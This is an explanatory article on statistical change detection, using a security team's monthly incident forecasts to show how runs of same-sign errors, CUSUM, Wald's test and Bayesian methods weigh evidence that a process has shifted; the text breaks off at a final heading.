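# Detecting when a persistent directional error signals that the world has changed

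## What a run of errors in one direction can mean

Change detection is the branch of statistics that studies whether and when the process behind a series of observations has changed. It began in industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, and engineers, hospitals and economists now use it. Most of its methods work best on a long record, but people who notice that their forecasts keep missing in the same direction often have to decide whether the process has changed from only a few forecasts and outcomes.

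Suppose a company's security team uses a statistical model that predicts 40 security incidents a month. Over the last seven months the team has handled 41, 44, 42, 46, 41, 43 and 42, so every forecast was too low. The team could leave the model alone, add two or three incidents to each forecast, or discard the model and fit a new one to recent months. The sensible choice depends on why the forecasts were all too low.

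The *forecast error* is the observed value minus the predicted value. The seven errors here are +1, +4, +2, +6, +1, +3 and +2, and a positive error means the forecast was too low. Part of any error is *noise*, the month-to-month scatter that the model cannot predict. A model has a *bias* if its errors do not average to zero over the long run. A *directional error* is a run of errors that mostly share one sign, whatever the cause.

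A *regime change* is a lasting change in the process that produces the data, and the *change-point* is the moment it happens. In a *level shift*, the average jumps and stays at its new value, as might happen if the company bought a smaller firm and took on its incidents. In a *slope change*, the rate of growth changes. The health-policy guide *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models* distinguishes both from a *pulse*, a sudden change that lasts for one or a few observations before the series returns to its old level. A single bad month of phishing is a pulse, and a model that missed it may still be good.

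A detector is a rule that reads the errors as they arrive and at some point raises an alarm. An alarm before any change has happened is a *false alarm*. *Detection delay* is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe the usual design problem as a trade between the two. The designer sets a minimum for the *average run length*, which is how many observations pass on average before an alarm when nothing has changed, and then makes the delay as short as possible. (The "run" in that phrase is the detector's running time and has nothing to do with runs of same-sign errors.)

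### Rival explanations

A real change is one of at least seven possible explanations for the team's record. The explanations differ in what they imply about the errors before the run, which the team can look up today, and about future errors.

| Explanation | Errors before the run | Errors still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Both signs, averaging near zero | Even odds of either sign |
| Bias from the start | Mostly positive, by a similar amount | Mostly positive, by a similar amount |
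| One shared shock | Both signs | Positive until the shock fades, then both signs |
| Deliberate shading | Mostly positive, and larger when outcomes were harder to predict | Mostly positive while the costs of error stay the same |
| Changed measurement | Both signs until the counting changed | Mostly positive, but back to normal if the team counts the old way |
| Selection of an odd-looking series | Both signs | Even odds of either sign |
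| Regime change | Both signs until the change-point | Mostly positive: steady in size after a level shift, growing after a slope change |

The earlier errors are the easiest evidence to get, but they can mislead in two ways. First, if the team fitted the model to those same months, the fitting will usually have made the errors there average about zero, so a model that was always going to forecast badly will look as if it broke on the day it went into use. Only errors from forecasts made before the outcome was known count. Second, averaging over the whole record can hide a change. Capistrán Carmona (2005), in *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts*, found that the US central bank's inflation forecasts were too low until about 1979 and too high from then until about 1991. The errors from the two periods cancelled out, so an earlier study of the same years had judged the forecasts unbiased.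 A plot of the errors in date order would have shown the switch.

A shared shock is harder to separate from a regime change, because the two look identical for a while. If attackers start exploiting a newly discovered software flaw in January and companies take until July to patch it, the team gets seven positive errors from one piece of bad luck. Long forecast horizons make this worse. A model that predicts twelve months ahead will have issued a year's worth of forecasts before the flaw was discovered, and all of them will miss it. Capistrán Carmona points out that even the best possible forecasts have errors free of autocorrelation (the tendency of one error to resemble the one before) only when they look one step ahead.

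When many forecasters miss in the same direction, their number can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) examined 108 professional forecasters of US output growth and found that 90 had forecast too low on average. Because they were all predicting the same economy, their errors amount to far fewer than 90 separate pieces of evidence.

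Elliott and colleagues had a different explanation for that pattern: forecasters shade their numbers on purpose. If misses in one direction do more harm, the forecast that minimises expected loss is biased. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) worked out the size of that bias in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*. Suppose the security team considers each incident over-predicted four times as bad as each incident under-predicted, perhaps because managers resent paying for idle staff. The team's best forecast is then the 20th percentile of the possible outcomes. The true count lands above it in 80% of months, so seven positive errors in a row have a probability of 0.8^7, or about 21%. A team more worried about under-predicting would shade upwards, and seven positive errors would be more surprising for that team than for a forecaster who doesn't shade.

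Shading also grows with uncertainty. Christoffersen and Diebold solve a case in which the noise is normally distributed and the loss rises exponentially on one side. The optimal forecast is then the expected value plus (a/2)σ², where a measures how lopsided the loss is and σ² is the variance of the forecast error. Doubling the typical size of the noise quadruples the shading, so the errors would become more one-sided even if the average outcome stayed the same.

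How common this is in practice remains uncertain. Elliott and colleagues tested the joint assumption that a forecaster was rational and weighed both kinds of miss equally, and could reject it for close to 30% of their forecasters. Once they allowed unequal weights, the rejection rate fell to about 5%, which is what chance alone would produce in a test at the 5% level. They add that such tests are weak on samples as short as theirs, and a free parameter for the weighting can absorb a good deal of plain error. The security team can settle the matter more easily by asking whoever publishes the forecast whether anyone adjusts the model's output and what the model was built to minimise.

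The first step, before any statistics, is to check whether the measurement has changed. New logging software can raise the count of incidents while the number of attacks stays flat. *Reported clinical breast examination activity in Bangladesh, 2019–2025* analyses monthly counts sent in by health facilities, which can change because more facilities report. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis on examinations per reporting facility, and again on a fixed group of 48 facilities that had reported consistently. Like the main analysis, neither showed a significant change. The security team could likewise count incidents per monitored machine, or only on machines it has monitored all along.

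The person looking at the chart is the one least able to see that selection may explain the run. Authorities tend to put red-light cameras at intersections with very high crash counts. According to the review *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes*, those counts are likely to fall afterwards with or without a camera, an effect called regression to the mean. At a real black spot the high count persists into the next period, so *Analysis of historical road accident data supporting autonomous vehicle control strategies* recommends checking the next period's accidents. The security team should likewise give most weight to errors that arrive after someone first pointed out the run.

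The remaining explanation is a real change. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019) advises hospital managers in England to reset a baseline only if the data show a significant shift, they can identify a real change in the process that produced it, and the shift has lasted for an appropriate number of observations. The guide uses dice to show the danger of resetting too early. A die was rolled 15 times, then 20 was added to each of the next 12 rolls to create a genuine level shift. An imaginary analyst correctly spotted the shift but recalculated the chart's limits from only the first four shifted rolls. The new limits produced three further signals in the weeks that followed, although nothing else had changed.

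Requiring an identified cause before concluding that the world has changed is a reasonable safeguard, but a weak one if the search for causes starts after the run of errors, because some plausible event will have happened in almost any month. The tutorial *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* gives a stricter rule for a related problem. Researchers should decide beforehand whether they expect a change in level, in slope or after a lag, because choosing the shape from the outcome data makes them more likely to mistake random fluctuation for an effect.

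### The arithmetic of runs

Only the chance explanation comes with exact probabilities. If each error is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the probability that seven given errors are all positive is (1/2)^7, or 1 in 128. The team would have been just as likely to notice seven negative errors, so the relevant probability is twice that, 1 in 64. In general, the probability that the last k errors share a sign is 2 × (1/2)^k.

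This figure holds for a single check on a date fixed in advance. A team that checks every month is more likely to see a run by chance at some point, so the useful number is the average wait until a run of k appears. ThatsMaths' *Twenty Heads in Succession* (2016) uses recursion to find the average wait, w, in the simplest case, a single head. The first toss is always needed, and half the time it lands tails and the wait starts again, so w = 1 + w/2 and w = 2.

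The same reasoning works for a run in either direction. Let E_k be the average number of errors needed for a run of k. Once a run has reached k − 1, the next error either completes it or has the opposite sign and starts a new run. So E_k = E_(k−1) + 1 + ½(E_k − 1), which simplifies to E_k = 2E_(k−1) + 1. Since E_1 = 1, the values are 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, and in general E_k = 2^k − 1.

| Length of run (k) | Chance that the last k errors share a sign | Average wait for such a run | Chance that at least one of 20 independent series ends in one |
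|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 15 | 93% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 31 | 72% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 63 | 47% |
| 7 | 1.6% | 127 | 27% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 255 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1,023 | 4% |

A team that reacts to every run of five monthly errors in the same direction will raise a false alarm after 31 months on average. If it waits for a run of seven, the average is 127 months, or more than ten years.

People underestimate how long chance runs get. *Long Run Predictions* (Schilling, 1994) shows that the longest run of heads or tails in n tosses of a fair coin is typically about log2(n), and that 63% of all sequences of 250 tosses contain a run of at least eight. Most people asked to invent a random sequence are reluctant to write down more than four or five of the same result in a row. Schilling's most extreme case is the Monte Carlo roulette wheel that came up black 26 times running in 1913. The odds against that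 in 26 specified spins were about 68 million to one, but he estimates that honest wheels have spun half a billion times in all, and the expected longest run in that many spins is about 27.

The seven errors in the security team's case raise the same difficulty on a small scale. Cook (2012), in *Probability of long runs*, recounts a telephone call about trial software that was supposed to assign subjects at random and had just produced seven A's in a row. The probability that the next seven assignments will all be A's is (1/2)^7, but the caller had noticed a run that could have started anywhere in the trial. With 200 subjects, Schilling's formula gives a typical longest run of between six and seven A's.

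The longer the record searched, the longer a run should be before it counts as a signal. *Run Charts Revisited* (Anhøj and Olesen, 2014) proposes a limit of log2(n) + 3, rounded to the nearest whole number, where n is the number of observations that do not fall exactly on the centre line. In the paper's simulations, this limit kept false signals near 5% for charts of any length. With 12 to 22 observations the limit is seven, so a run must reach eight to count. NHS England and NHS Improvement accept seven months on one side of the mean as a significant change. The security team's run therefore meets the NHS rule but, if it comes at the end of a 20-month record, falls one month short under Anhøj and Olesen's. Their limit seems the better guide here because it adjusts for the length of the record searched.

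Both rules assume that an error is equally likely to be positive or negative, which may not be true even if the model is unbiased. An unbiased model's errors average to zero, but more than half of them can still fall on one side. Incident counts tend to be ordinary in many months and very high in a few, so a forecast of the average will be slightly too high most of the time and much too low occasionally. If only 40% of errors are positive, the probability of seven positive errors in a row is 0.16%, compared with 2.8% for seven negative ones.

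### Watching many series

Few teams watch only one number. If this team tracks 20 independent series, such as phishing reports, malware detections and lost laptops, the chance that at least one of them ends with six errors of the same sign is 1 − (31/32)^20, or about 47%. A new run of seven will appear in one of the series roughly every six months. If a colleague picks the oddest of the 20 charts to bring to a meeting, everyone else sees a run of seven that looks like a 1-in-64 event.

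*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that better detectors do not solve this problem. A guarantee on the average run length of each series does not guarantee the accuracy of the list of series that the team reports as changed. Suppose no series ever changes and the team reports at the first alarm. Every change in that report is false, even if the detector takes 10,000 observations on average to raise its first false alarm. The same is true of any detector whose average time to a false alarm is finite.

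Their remedy is to let the permitted error grow with the time spent watching. The team picks an error budget, such as an expected 10% of reported changes being false, and an average watching period, such as 24 months. Dividing the budget by the period gives an error rate of about 0.4% per month, which requires an average wait of at least 240 months before the first false alarm in any of the series. To achieve that using runs alone on 20 independent series, the team would have to ignore every run shorter than thirteen.

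Some methods pool moderate evidence from many series and raise one alarm for the whole set. Dandapanthula and Ramdas found that these methods can react sooner than methods that must also identify which series changed. If counts of phishing, malware and lost laptops all start running above forecast in the same month, the team has good reason to suspect a common cause, though that cause may be a temporary shock or a change in how incidents are counted.

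### What the signs leave out

Counting signs requires no assumption about the shape of the noise, which is why Anhøj and Olesen recommend it where no baseline data exist. It works tolerably for moderate shifts. When the average moved by one standard deviation of the noise, about 70% of their simulated 20-point charts gave a signal. However, an error of +1 counts as much as an error of +20.

If the model's monthly errors normally have a standard deviation of 6, the average of seven independent errors has a standard deviation of 6/√7, or about 2.3. The security team's seven errors average 2.7, which is 1.2 standard deviations from zero. Chance would produce an average at least that far from zero about 23% of the time, so the size of the average is unremarkable. If the errors were instead +8, +12, +9, +7, +11, +13 and +10, the signs and the 1-in-64 figure would be the same, but the average would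 be 10. Chance would produce an average that extreme only about once in 100,000 tries.

Looking only at the signs of errors can also hide a change. With errors of +12, +9, +14, −1, +11, +13 and +10, the longest run is three, so no rule based on runs would flag a change, although the average error is nearly as extreme as before. Signs cannot distinguish a level shift from a slope change either, because the difference is whether the errors grow. Some methods use the sizes of the errors as well. Detectors such as CUSUM add up errors beyond a small allowance, and methods based on likelihood ratios compare how probable the data are with and without a change.

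## How quickly any method can detect a shift

Suppose a model's last ten forecast errors, measured in standard deviations of the noise, were −0.4, 0.7, −0.9, 0.2, 1.3, 0.6, 1.5, 0.8, 1.9 and 1.1. The last seven are positive, like the security team's, but larger relative to the noise. The oldest detector in quality control is Walter Shewhart's control chart, which raises an alarm when a measurement falls outside fixed limits, commonly three standard deviations from the expected value. With those limits, it would raise no alarm here, since the largest error is 1.9. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) point out in *Quickest Change Detection* that such a chart ignores every measurement except the latest and can take unacceptably long to detect small changes.

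A faster detector has to combine the evidence from several errors, so it needs a score for each one.

### Scoring an error

Assume that the errors average 0 before any change and δ after it, with normal noise of standard deviation 1 throughout. The probability density of an error x is then proportional to exp(−x²/2) before the change and to exp(−(x − δ)²/2) after it. Dividing the second by the first gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the error is if the change has happened than if it hasn't:

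likelihood ratio = exp(δx − δ²/2)

An error's score is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, δ(x − δ/2). For a shift of one standard deviation, δ is 1 and the score is x − 0.5. An error of 0.5 is halfway between the old and new averages, so it is equally probable under both and scores zero. The error of 1.9 scores 1.4, so it is about 4.1 (e^1.4) times more probable after a change than before. The error of −0.9 scores −1.4, so it is about 4.1 times less probable after a change. If the errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so their scores add.

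Every detector described in *Change Detection Algorithms*, a chapter of Basseville and Nikiforov's 1993 textbook, relies on this score having a negative average before the change and a positive average after it. With normal noise, the average is −δ²/2 before and +δ²/2 after. Because δ is squared, a shift half as large supplies a quarter as much evidence per error.

### Wald's test and Page's CUSUM

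The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, adds up such scores as the observations arrive and stops when the total crosses one of two boundaries. Crossing the upper boundary means accepting that the average is δ, and crossing the lower one means accepting that it is 0.

The boundaries depend on the error rates the user will tolerate. If the test declares a change once the likelihood ratio reaches 19, every sequence of errors that triggers this verdict is at least 19 times as probable with the change as without it. The test is therefore at most 1/19 as likely to declare a change when nothing has changed as when something has, which limits the probability of a false alarm to about 5%. The same reasoning gives a lower boundary of 1/19. In natural logarithms, the two boundaries are +2.94 and −2.94.

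Stopping early saves data. To tell an average of 1 from an average of 0 with 5% error rates, a test with a fixed sample size needs 11 observations, while Wald's test needs about seven on average.

| Period | Error | Score (error − 0.5) | Wald's total | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −0.9 | −1.4 | −2.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −2.4 | 0 |
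| 5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.5 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 4.2 |

Wald's test reaches no decision on the ten-error series. Its total is only 1.8 after ten periods, because the first four errors bring it to 2.4 below zero and most of what the later errors add only offsets that. The test was designed for data from a single, unchanging process, such as a batch of parts that is either good or bad, whereas a monitored process may start good and then change. If the third error had been slightly lower, the test would have ended with a decision of "no change" just before the large errors began.

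E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge solved this in 1954. As *Change Detection Algorithms* explains, his idea was to restart Wald's test each time it accepts "no change", and to set the lower boundary at zero so that it restarts as soon as the total turns negative. The result is the *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum. After each error, the rule is:

new sum = old sum + error − allowance, or zero if that is negative

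The detector raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. The allowance of 0.5 comes from the likelihood ratio. For a shift of size δ, the score δ(x − δ/2) is proportional to x − δ/2, so the allowance is half the shift the user wants to detect. According to lecture slides by Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, this choice gives the shortest average delay for that shift among CUSUM charts with the same average run length.

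Because of the restarts, the current CUSUM equals the highest total that Wald's test could have reached by now from any past starting period. A user who doesn't know when the change happened is therefore in effect running a separate test from every possible start date. In the example, the highest total comes from starting at period 5, just after the sum was last at zero, so the detector estimates that the change occurred then. The scores from period 5 onwards add up to 4.2, which means those six errors are about 67 (e^4.2) times as probable with a one-unit shift as without one.

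A threshold of 4 produces an alarm at period 10, but a threshold of 5 does not. The right choice depends on how often each would give a false alarm. A CUSUM with this allowance reaches 4 by chance about once in 340 periods and 5 about once in 940, according to a formula given below.

The security team's original seven errors look much weaker by this measure. With noise of standard deviation 6, the allowance is 3 incidents, and the errors +1, +4, +2, +6, +1, +3 and +2 leave the sum at zero after the seventh month. The larger set, +8, +12, +9, +7, +11, +13 and +10, reaches the threshold of 30 incidents (five standard deviations) in the fifth month. The set with one negative error, +12, +9, +14, −1, +11, +13 and +10, also reaches it in the fifth month, though no rule based on runs would have flagged it.

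These sums respond only to forecasts that are too low. To catch shifts in either direction, Page ran a second CUSUM on the errors with their signs reversed. Two sums with the same threshold give false alarms about twice as often as one.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page designed his rule to be practical and did not prove that it was the best available. A proof would need a definition of "best" other than "fastest for every change-point". No detector can meet that standard, because a rule that always raises an alarm in period 20 has the shortest possible delay for a change in that period.

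Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, instead judged detectors by their worst-case delay, which is the largest average delay over all possible change-points and all possible sequences of errors before the change. The aim is to minimise this delay for a given minimum average run length. Lorden proved that CUSUM is *asymptotically* optimal, which means that as the required average run length grows without limit, the ratio of its worst-case delay to the smallest achievable one approaches 1. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a tribute to Lorden's work, describes this as the first optimality result for the worst-case problem.

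Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, extended the result beyond the limit of very rare false alarms, so it also applies to someone who accepts one every 50 periods. Among all detectors with at least a given average run length, none has a smaller worst-case delay than a CUSUM whose threshold gives exactly that run length. The theorem covers every rule that uses only the errors so far, however complicated.

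CUSUM's optimality also requires that the errors be independent and that the designer know their distribution both before and after the change. *Change Detection Algorithms* stresses that CUSUM is optimal for only one size of shift, which the user has to pick in advance. It suggests picking the smallest shift worth detecting, the most likely one, or the one that would do the most harm if missed.

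Some statisticians consider Lorden's worst case too pessimistic, because it assumes that the errors just before the change were as unfavorable to detection as possible. For CUSUM, this means that they left the sum at zero. In 1985 Moshe Pollak proposed a milder measure, which still takes the worst change-point but averages over the errors before it. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, defends Lorden's measure by comparing what the two assume about the cause of the change. Pollak's measure fits changes that arrive independently of the data, while Lorden's also allows for changes triggered by events that the data partly reveal. For the security team, an attacker who waits for a quiet month before changing tactics would cause such a change, and the quiet month would have brought the CUSUM down to zero.

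Pollak's version of the problem was not fully solved for decades, until Tajer (2026), in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, solved it for every finite average run length. The near-optimal rules in that solution update a weighted sum of likelihood ratios, with weights and alarm thresholds that can vary over time. In one model with yes-or-no observations, the best rule is strictly better than any rule of the standard type with a constant threshold. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal under Pollak's measure too, so the room for improvement on it shrinks as false alarms become rarer.

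The best detector depends on the goal. Moustakides (2014), in *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test*, judged detectors by their probability of detecting the change instead of by their average delay. Shewhart's test, which uses one observation at a time, is the best detector under that criterion. But average delay is more relevant to a forecaster deciding when to replace a model, because each period of delay usually adds to the harm.

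### How long detection takes

David Siegmund's approximation gives the average number of periods before a CUSUM raises an alarm. Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, set it out and tested it by simulation. Let μ be the true average error minus the allowance, and let b be the threshold plus 1.166, a correction for the sum overshooting the threshold. With noise of standard deviation 1, the average time to an alarm is:

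(exp(−2μb) + 2μb − 1) / (2μ²), or b² when μ is zero

The same formula gives both quantities a designer needs. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, b is 6.166. When there is no shift, μ is −0.5 and the average run length is 938 periods. After a shift of one standard deviation, μ is +0.5 and the detection delay is 10.3 periods, counting the period of the alarm itself.

The next table repeats the calculation for other shifts. Each cell uses an allowance of half the shift and a threshold that gives the stated false-alarm rate.

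| One false alarm per | Shift of 2 standard deviations | Shift of 1 | Shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 periods | 1.8 | 4.8 | 10.9 |
| 200 periods | 2.5 | 7.3 | 19.3 |
| 938 periods | 3.3 | 10.3 | 30.6 |

These are worst-case delays in Lorden's sense, because the formula starts the sum at zero when the shift arrives. Moustakides's 1986 theorem implies that, to within the accuracy of the approximation, no method can achieve shorter worst-case delays on independent normal errors unless it uses information that the errors do not contain.

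Detection delay depends much more on the size of the shift than on the tolerance for false alarms. After a change, evidence accumulates at an average of δ²/2 per period, and the amount required grows only with the logarithm of the average run length. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about five periods to the delay for a one-unit shift, while halving the shift to 0.5 adds 20 periods in the bottom row. Veeravalli and Banerjee show a simulation in which a near-ideal detector took about 500 observations to find a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which was invisible on a chart.

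Simpler rules detect a shift more slowly. Both alternatives here give false alarms about as rarely as the CUSUM in the bottom row. A run of nine errors above zero occurs by chance once in 1,022 periods.

| Rule | Shift of 2 standard deviations | Shift of 1 | Shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM tuned to the shift | 3.3 | 10.3 | 30.6 |
| Nine positive errors in a row | 10 | 24 | 86 |
| One error above 3.07 | 7 | 52 | 197 |

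Tuning the CUSUM to the wrong shift delays detection less than using a cruder rule does. With the allowance fixed at 0.5 and the threshold at 5, the delays are 3.9, 10.3 and 38 periods, so a team that doesn't know how large a shift to expect loses little by tuning the CUSUM to a shift of one standard deviation.

Siegmund's formula is a close approximation for small shifts but does worse for large ones. For an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 3, it gives 118.6 periods with no shift and 17.4 after a shift of 0.5. The published values are 117.4 and 17.35, as listed in R Documentation's *xcusum.arl*, the help page of a program that calculates run lengths. For a shift of 3.5 standard deviations, the formula gives a delay of 1.5 periods. Chen and colleagues put the discrepancy at no more than 2%, but their simulations show an average delay of 1.7 periods for that shift. The left-hand column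 of the delay table is probably a little too low for the same reason.

Individual cases also varied widely in their simulations. With one false alarm per 200 periods on average, a one-unit shift took a mean of 7.3 periods to detect, with a standard deviation of 4.2. The time to a false alarm had a standard deviation of about 196 periods, nearly as large as its average, so a false alarm can come well before 200 periods have passed. The chance of one within the first 20 is close to 10%.

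Detection is slow with annual records. A CUSUM that averages one false alarm every 938 years takes ten years to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Accepting a false alarm every 50 years shortens the delay to about five years, but then a 20-year record in which nothing changed has roughly a 30% chance of containing a false alarm. At that same setting, a shift of half a standard deviation still takes 11 years to detect. A shift in annual data must be at least about two standard deviations to be detected within two or three years. Quarterly records allow faster detection if the shift is equally large relative to the noise. With one false alarm per 50 quarters, or 12.5 years, a shift of one standard deviation takes five quarters to detect.

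Splitting annual figures into quarterly ones does not produce that improvement by itself. Suppose each annual error is the sum of four independent quarterly errors. The noise in the annual total is then twice the quarterly noise, and the shift is four times the quarterly shift, so a shift of 1 standard deviation in the annual figures is a shift of 0.5 in the quarterly ones. One false alarm every 50 years is one every 200 quarters. In the delay table, the quarterly detector takes 19.3 quarters, or 4.8 years, the same as the annual detector, because splitting the data adds no evidence. A model with less noise does shorten the delay. Halving the noise turns a shift of 1 standard deviation into a shift of 2 and cuts the delay in the table's bottom row from 10.3 periods to 3.3.

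CUSUM also cannot distinguish a new shift from a bias that was there from the start. If a model has always forecast too low by a quarter of a standard deviation, the detector with allowance 0.5 and threshold 5 will raise an alarm every 142 periods on average, instead of the 938 expected without bias. Tests of forecast bias can check for such a long-standing error.

### The probability that a change has happened

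Whoever decides whether to replace the model would usually rather know the probability that the world has changed than a CUSUM value such as 4.2. Calculating that probability requires a *prior rate of change*, which is the probability, judged before seeing the errors, that a change happens in any one period.

The mathematician Albert Shiryaev worked out this Bayesian version of the problem in the early 1960s. In his model, a process that has not yet changed does so with probability ρ in each period. Veeravalli and Banerjee give the calculation as a formula that updates the probability of change after each observation. It is easier to follow in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the change has happened divided by the probability that it hasn't:

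new odds = (old odds + ρ) / (1 − ρ) × likelihood ratio of the latest error

The first part allows for a change in this period, and the second adds the evidence. With ρ = 1/100, the odds after period 9 of the ten-error series are 1.29. Adding 0.01 and dividing by 0.99 gives 1.31. The tenth error is 1.1, with a score of 0.6 and a likelihood ratio of e^0.6, or 1.82, so the new odds are 2.39. The probability of a change is 2.39/3.39, or 0.71.

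| After period | Prior rate 1/1000 | Prior rate 1/100 | Prior rate 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

Suppose three people see the same ten errors, having first put the chance of a change within ten periods at 1%, 10% and 40%. Afterwards, the first is fairly sure that nothing has changed and the third is fairly sure that something has. They agree on the strength of the evidence, since the errors multiply the odds of a change by about 23 for each of them. This is smaller than the 67 that CUSUM implies because the Bayesian calculation averages over all ten possible change-points, whereas CUSUM uses the most favourable one, chosen after the errors are seen.

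Shiryaev proved that, in this setting, raising an alarm once the probability of change passes a fixed level gives the shortest average delay of any rule with the same probability of a false alarm. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated this rule for a one-unit shift with a prior rate of 1/100. An alarm level of 0.8 gave an average delay of 6.9 periods and false alarms in 12% of cases. Raising the level to 0.9 gave a delay of 8.9 periods and 6% false alarms, and 0.99 gave 13.9 periods and 0.6%. The ten-error series has a probability of change of 0.71, so it would not yet set off any of these alarms, but one more error of +1.0 would raise the probability to 0.80.

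All of this assumes that the size of the shift is known, which is rarely true. *Change Detection Algorithms* describes a remedy, dating back to Wald, of averaging the likelihood ratio over the plausible sizes. If the shift is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that it could go in either direction, the ten errors multiply the odds by only about 6. Not knowing the size therefore lowers the three probabilities from 0.18, 0.71 and 0.94 to about 0.05, 0.38 and 0.80, and the middle forecaster should no longer consider a change probable.

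*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes an algorithm that handles an unknown new level and any number of changes. It keeps a probability for each possible time since the last change, called the run length (a different quantity from a detector's average run length). When a new observation arrives, the algorithm weights each run length's probability by how well the data since that supposed change predicted the observation. It then splits each probability between two possibilities, that the run continues and grows by one or that a change has just happened and the run length returns to zero. Finally, it rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. It also forecasts the next observation by averaging over all the run lengths, so a user can let the forecasts adapt gradually without ever declaring a change.

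### Where a prior rate can come from

The Bayesian answer for a short record depends heavily on ρ, which people tend to neglect when they judge such records by eye. The best way to estimate ρ is to count past changes in similar series. If the security team looked back over five years of 20 series, it would have 1,200 series-months, and finding 12 lasting changes would suggest a ρ of 1/100 per month.

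A single series is much less informative. One change in 60 months is compatible, at the 95% level, with rates from about 1/2,400 to 1/11. No change in 60 months rules out only rates above roughly 1/20, so it is compatible with all three columns of the probability table.

Engineers sometimes have better information. *Change Detection Algorithms* mentions estimates of component lifetimes from reliability studies, which show directly how often a machine part fails. The chapter also warns that information about change times is often very hard to obtain, and that the distribution of those times may drift. *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, by Karunamuni and Zhang, studies what to do when the prior is only partly known. In general, empirical Bayes methods estimate the missing part from data on earlier cases of the same kind.

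The rate need not be constant either. *BLAST* (2025), a method for finding changes in streams of images, recommends using knowledge of how changes arise in the system to set a rate that varies with the time since the last change. It uses a constant rate only when this knowledge is unavailable. The security team might reasonably use a higher rate in the month its company completes an acquisition, as long as it chooses that rate before seeing the month's errors.

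In practice people often just pick an average time between changes. Adams and MacKay assumed 250 observations for measurements from a drilled well, and 250 trading days, or about a year, for daily stock returns. For coal-mining disasters they assumed 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. They state these values without deriving them.

A critic can fairly object that such a number is invented, and that a forecaster who wants to keep an old model can pick a low one. This is less of a worry with long records. *Change Detection Algorithms* shows a simulated series of 50 observations with a true rate of 0.05, and describes an assumed rate of 0.001 as incorrect but acceptable, and one of 0.9 as unacceptable. On the ten-error series, however, 0.05 gives 0.94 and 0.001 gives 0.18. If the shift is real, someone who starts from 1/1000 will need about eight more periods, on average, to become as confident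 as someone who starts from 1/20 is today. That wait is tolerable with monthly data, but with annual data it is most of a decade.

The prior can even outweigh the data. Veeravalli and Banerjee compare the evidence per observation, which is δ²/2 for a normal shift, with the prior's contribution, −ln(1 − ρ). At a prior rate of 1/20, the prior contributes about 0.05 per period, more than the 0.03 from a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. As the shift gets smaller, the best rule approaches one that ignores the errors and raises an alarm on a date fixed in advance. For a 5% chance of a false alarm at this prior rate, that date would be period 59.

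The usual reply to the objection is that the alternatives depend on a similar judgement, but less visibly. Golubev (2018), in *On robust stopping times for detecting changes in distribution*, makes this point about methods based on hypothesis tests, where the prior information about the change-point is hidden in the average run length. A CUSUM threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about every 340 periods and a threshold of 5 gives one about every 940, and the ten errors alone are not enough to decide which is better. Suppose the team chooses 4 and real changes come once in 1,000 periods. It will get about three false alarms for every real change, so about a quarter of its alarms will be correct. If real changes come once in 100 periods, about three-quarters will be. Anyone who replaces a model whenever the alarm sounds is therefore acting as though changes are fairly common, even if they have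 not written down a rate.

The reply is good, but it does not make the two methods equally easy to check. The average run length describes the detector, and the team can check it by simulation if its model of the noise is right. A prior rate is a claim about the world, and it can be wrong for years without anyone finding out. But the Bayesian method separates two questions that a CUSUM threshold combines: how common changes are, and how bad a false alarm would be compared with a late one. This lets people who disagree see which question they disagree about.

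It also lets them report a result without agreeing on a rate. For the ten-error series, the probability of a one-unit shift passes 50% when the prior rate is about 1/230 per period, or one change every 19 years with monthly forecasts. A colleague who thinks lasting changes in security incidents happen more often than that should conclude that one has probably happened, if they also accept the assumed size of the shift.

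## Statistical tests for biased forecasts and broken models

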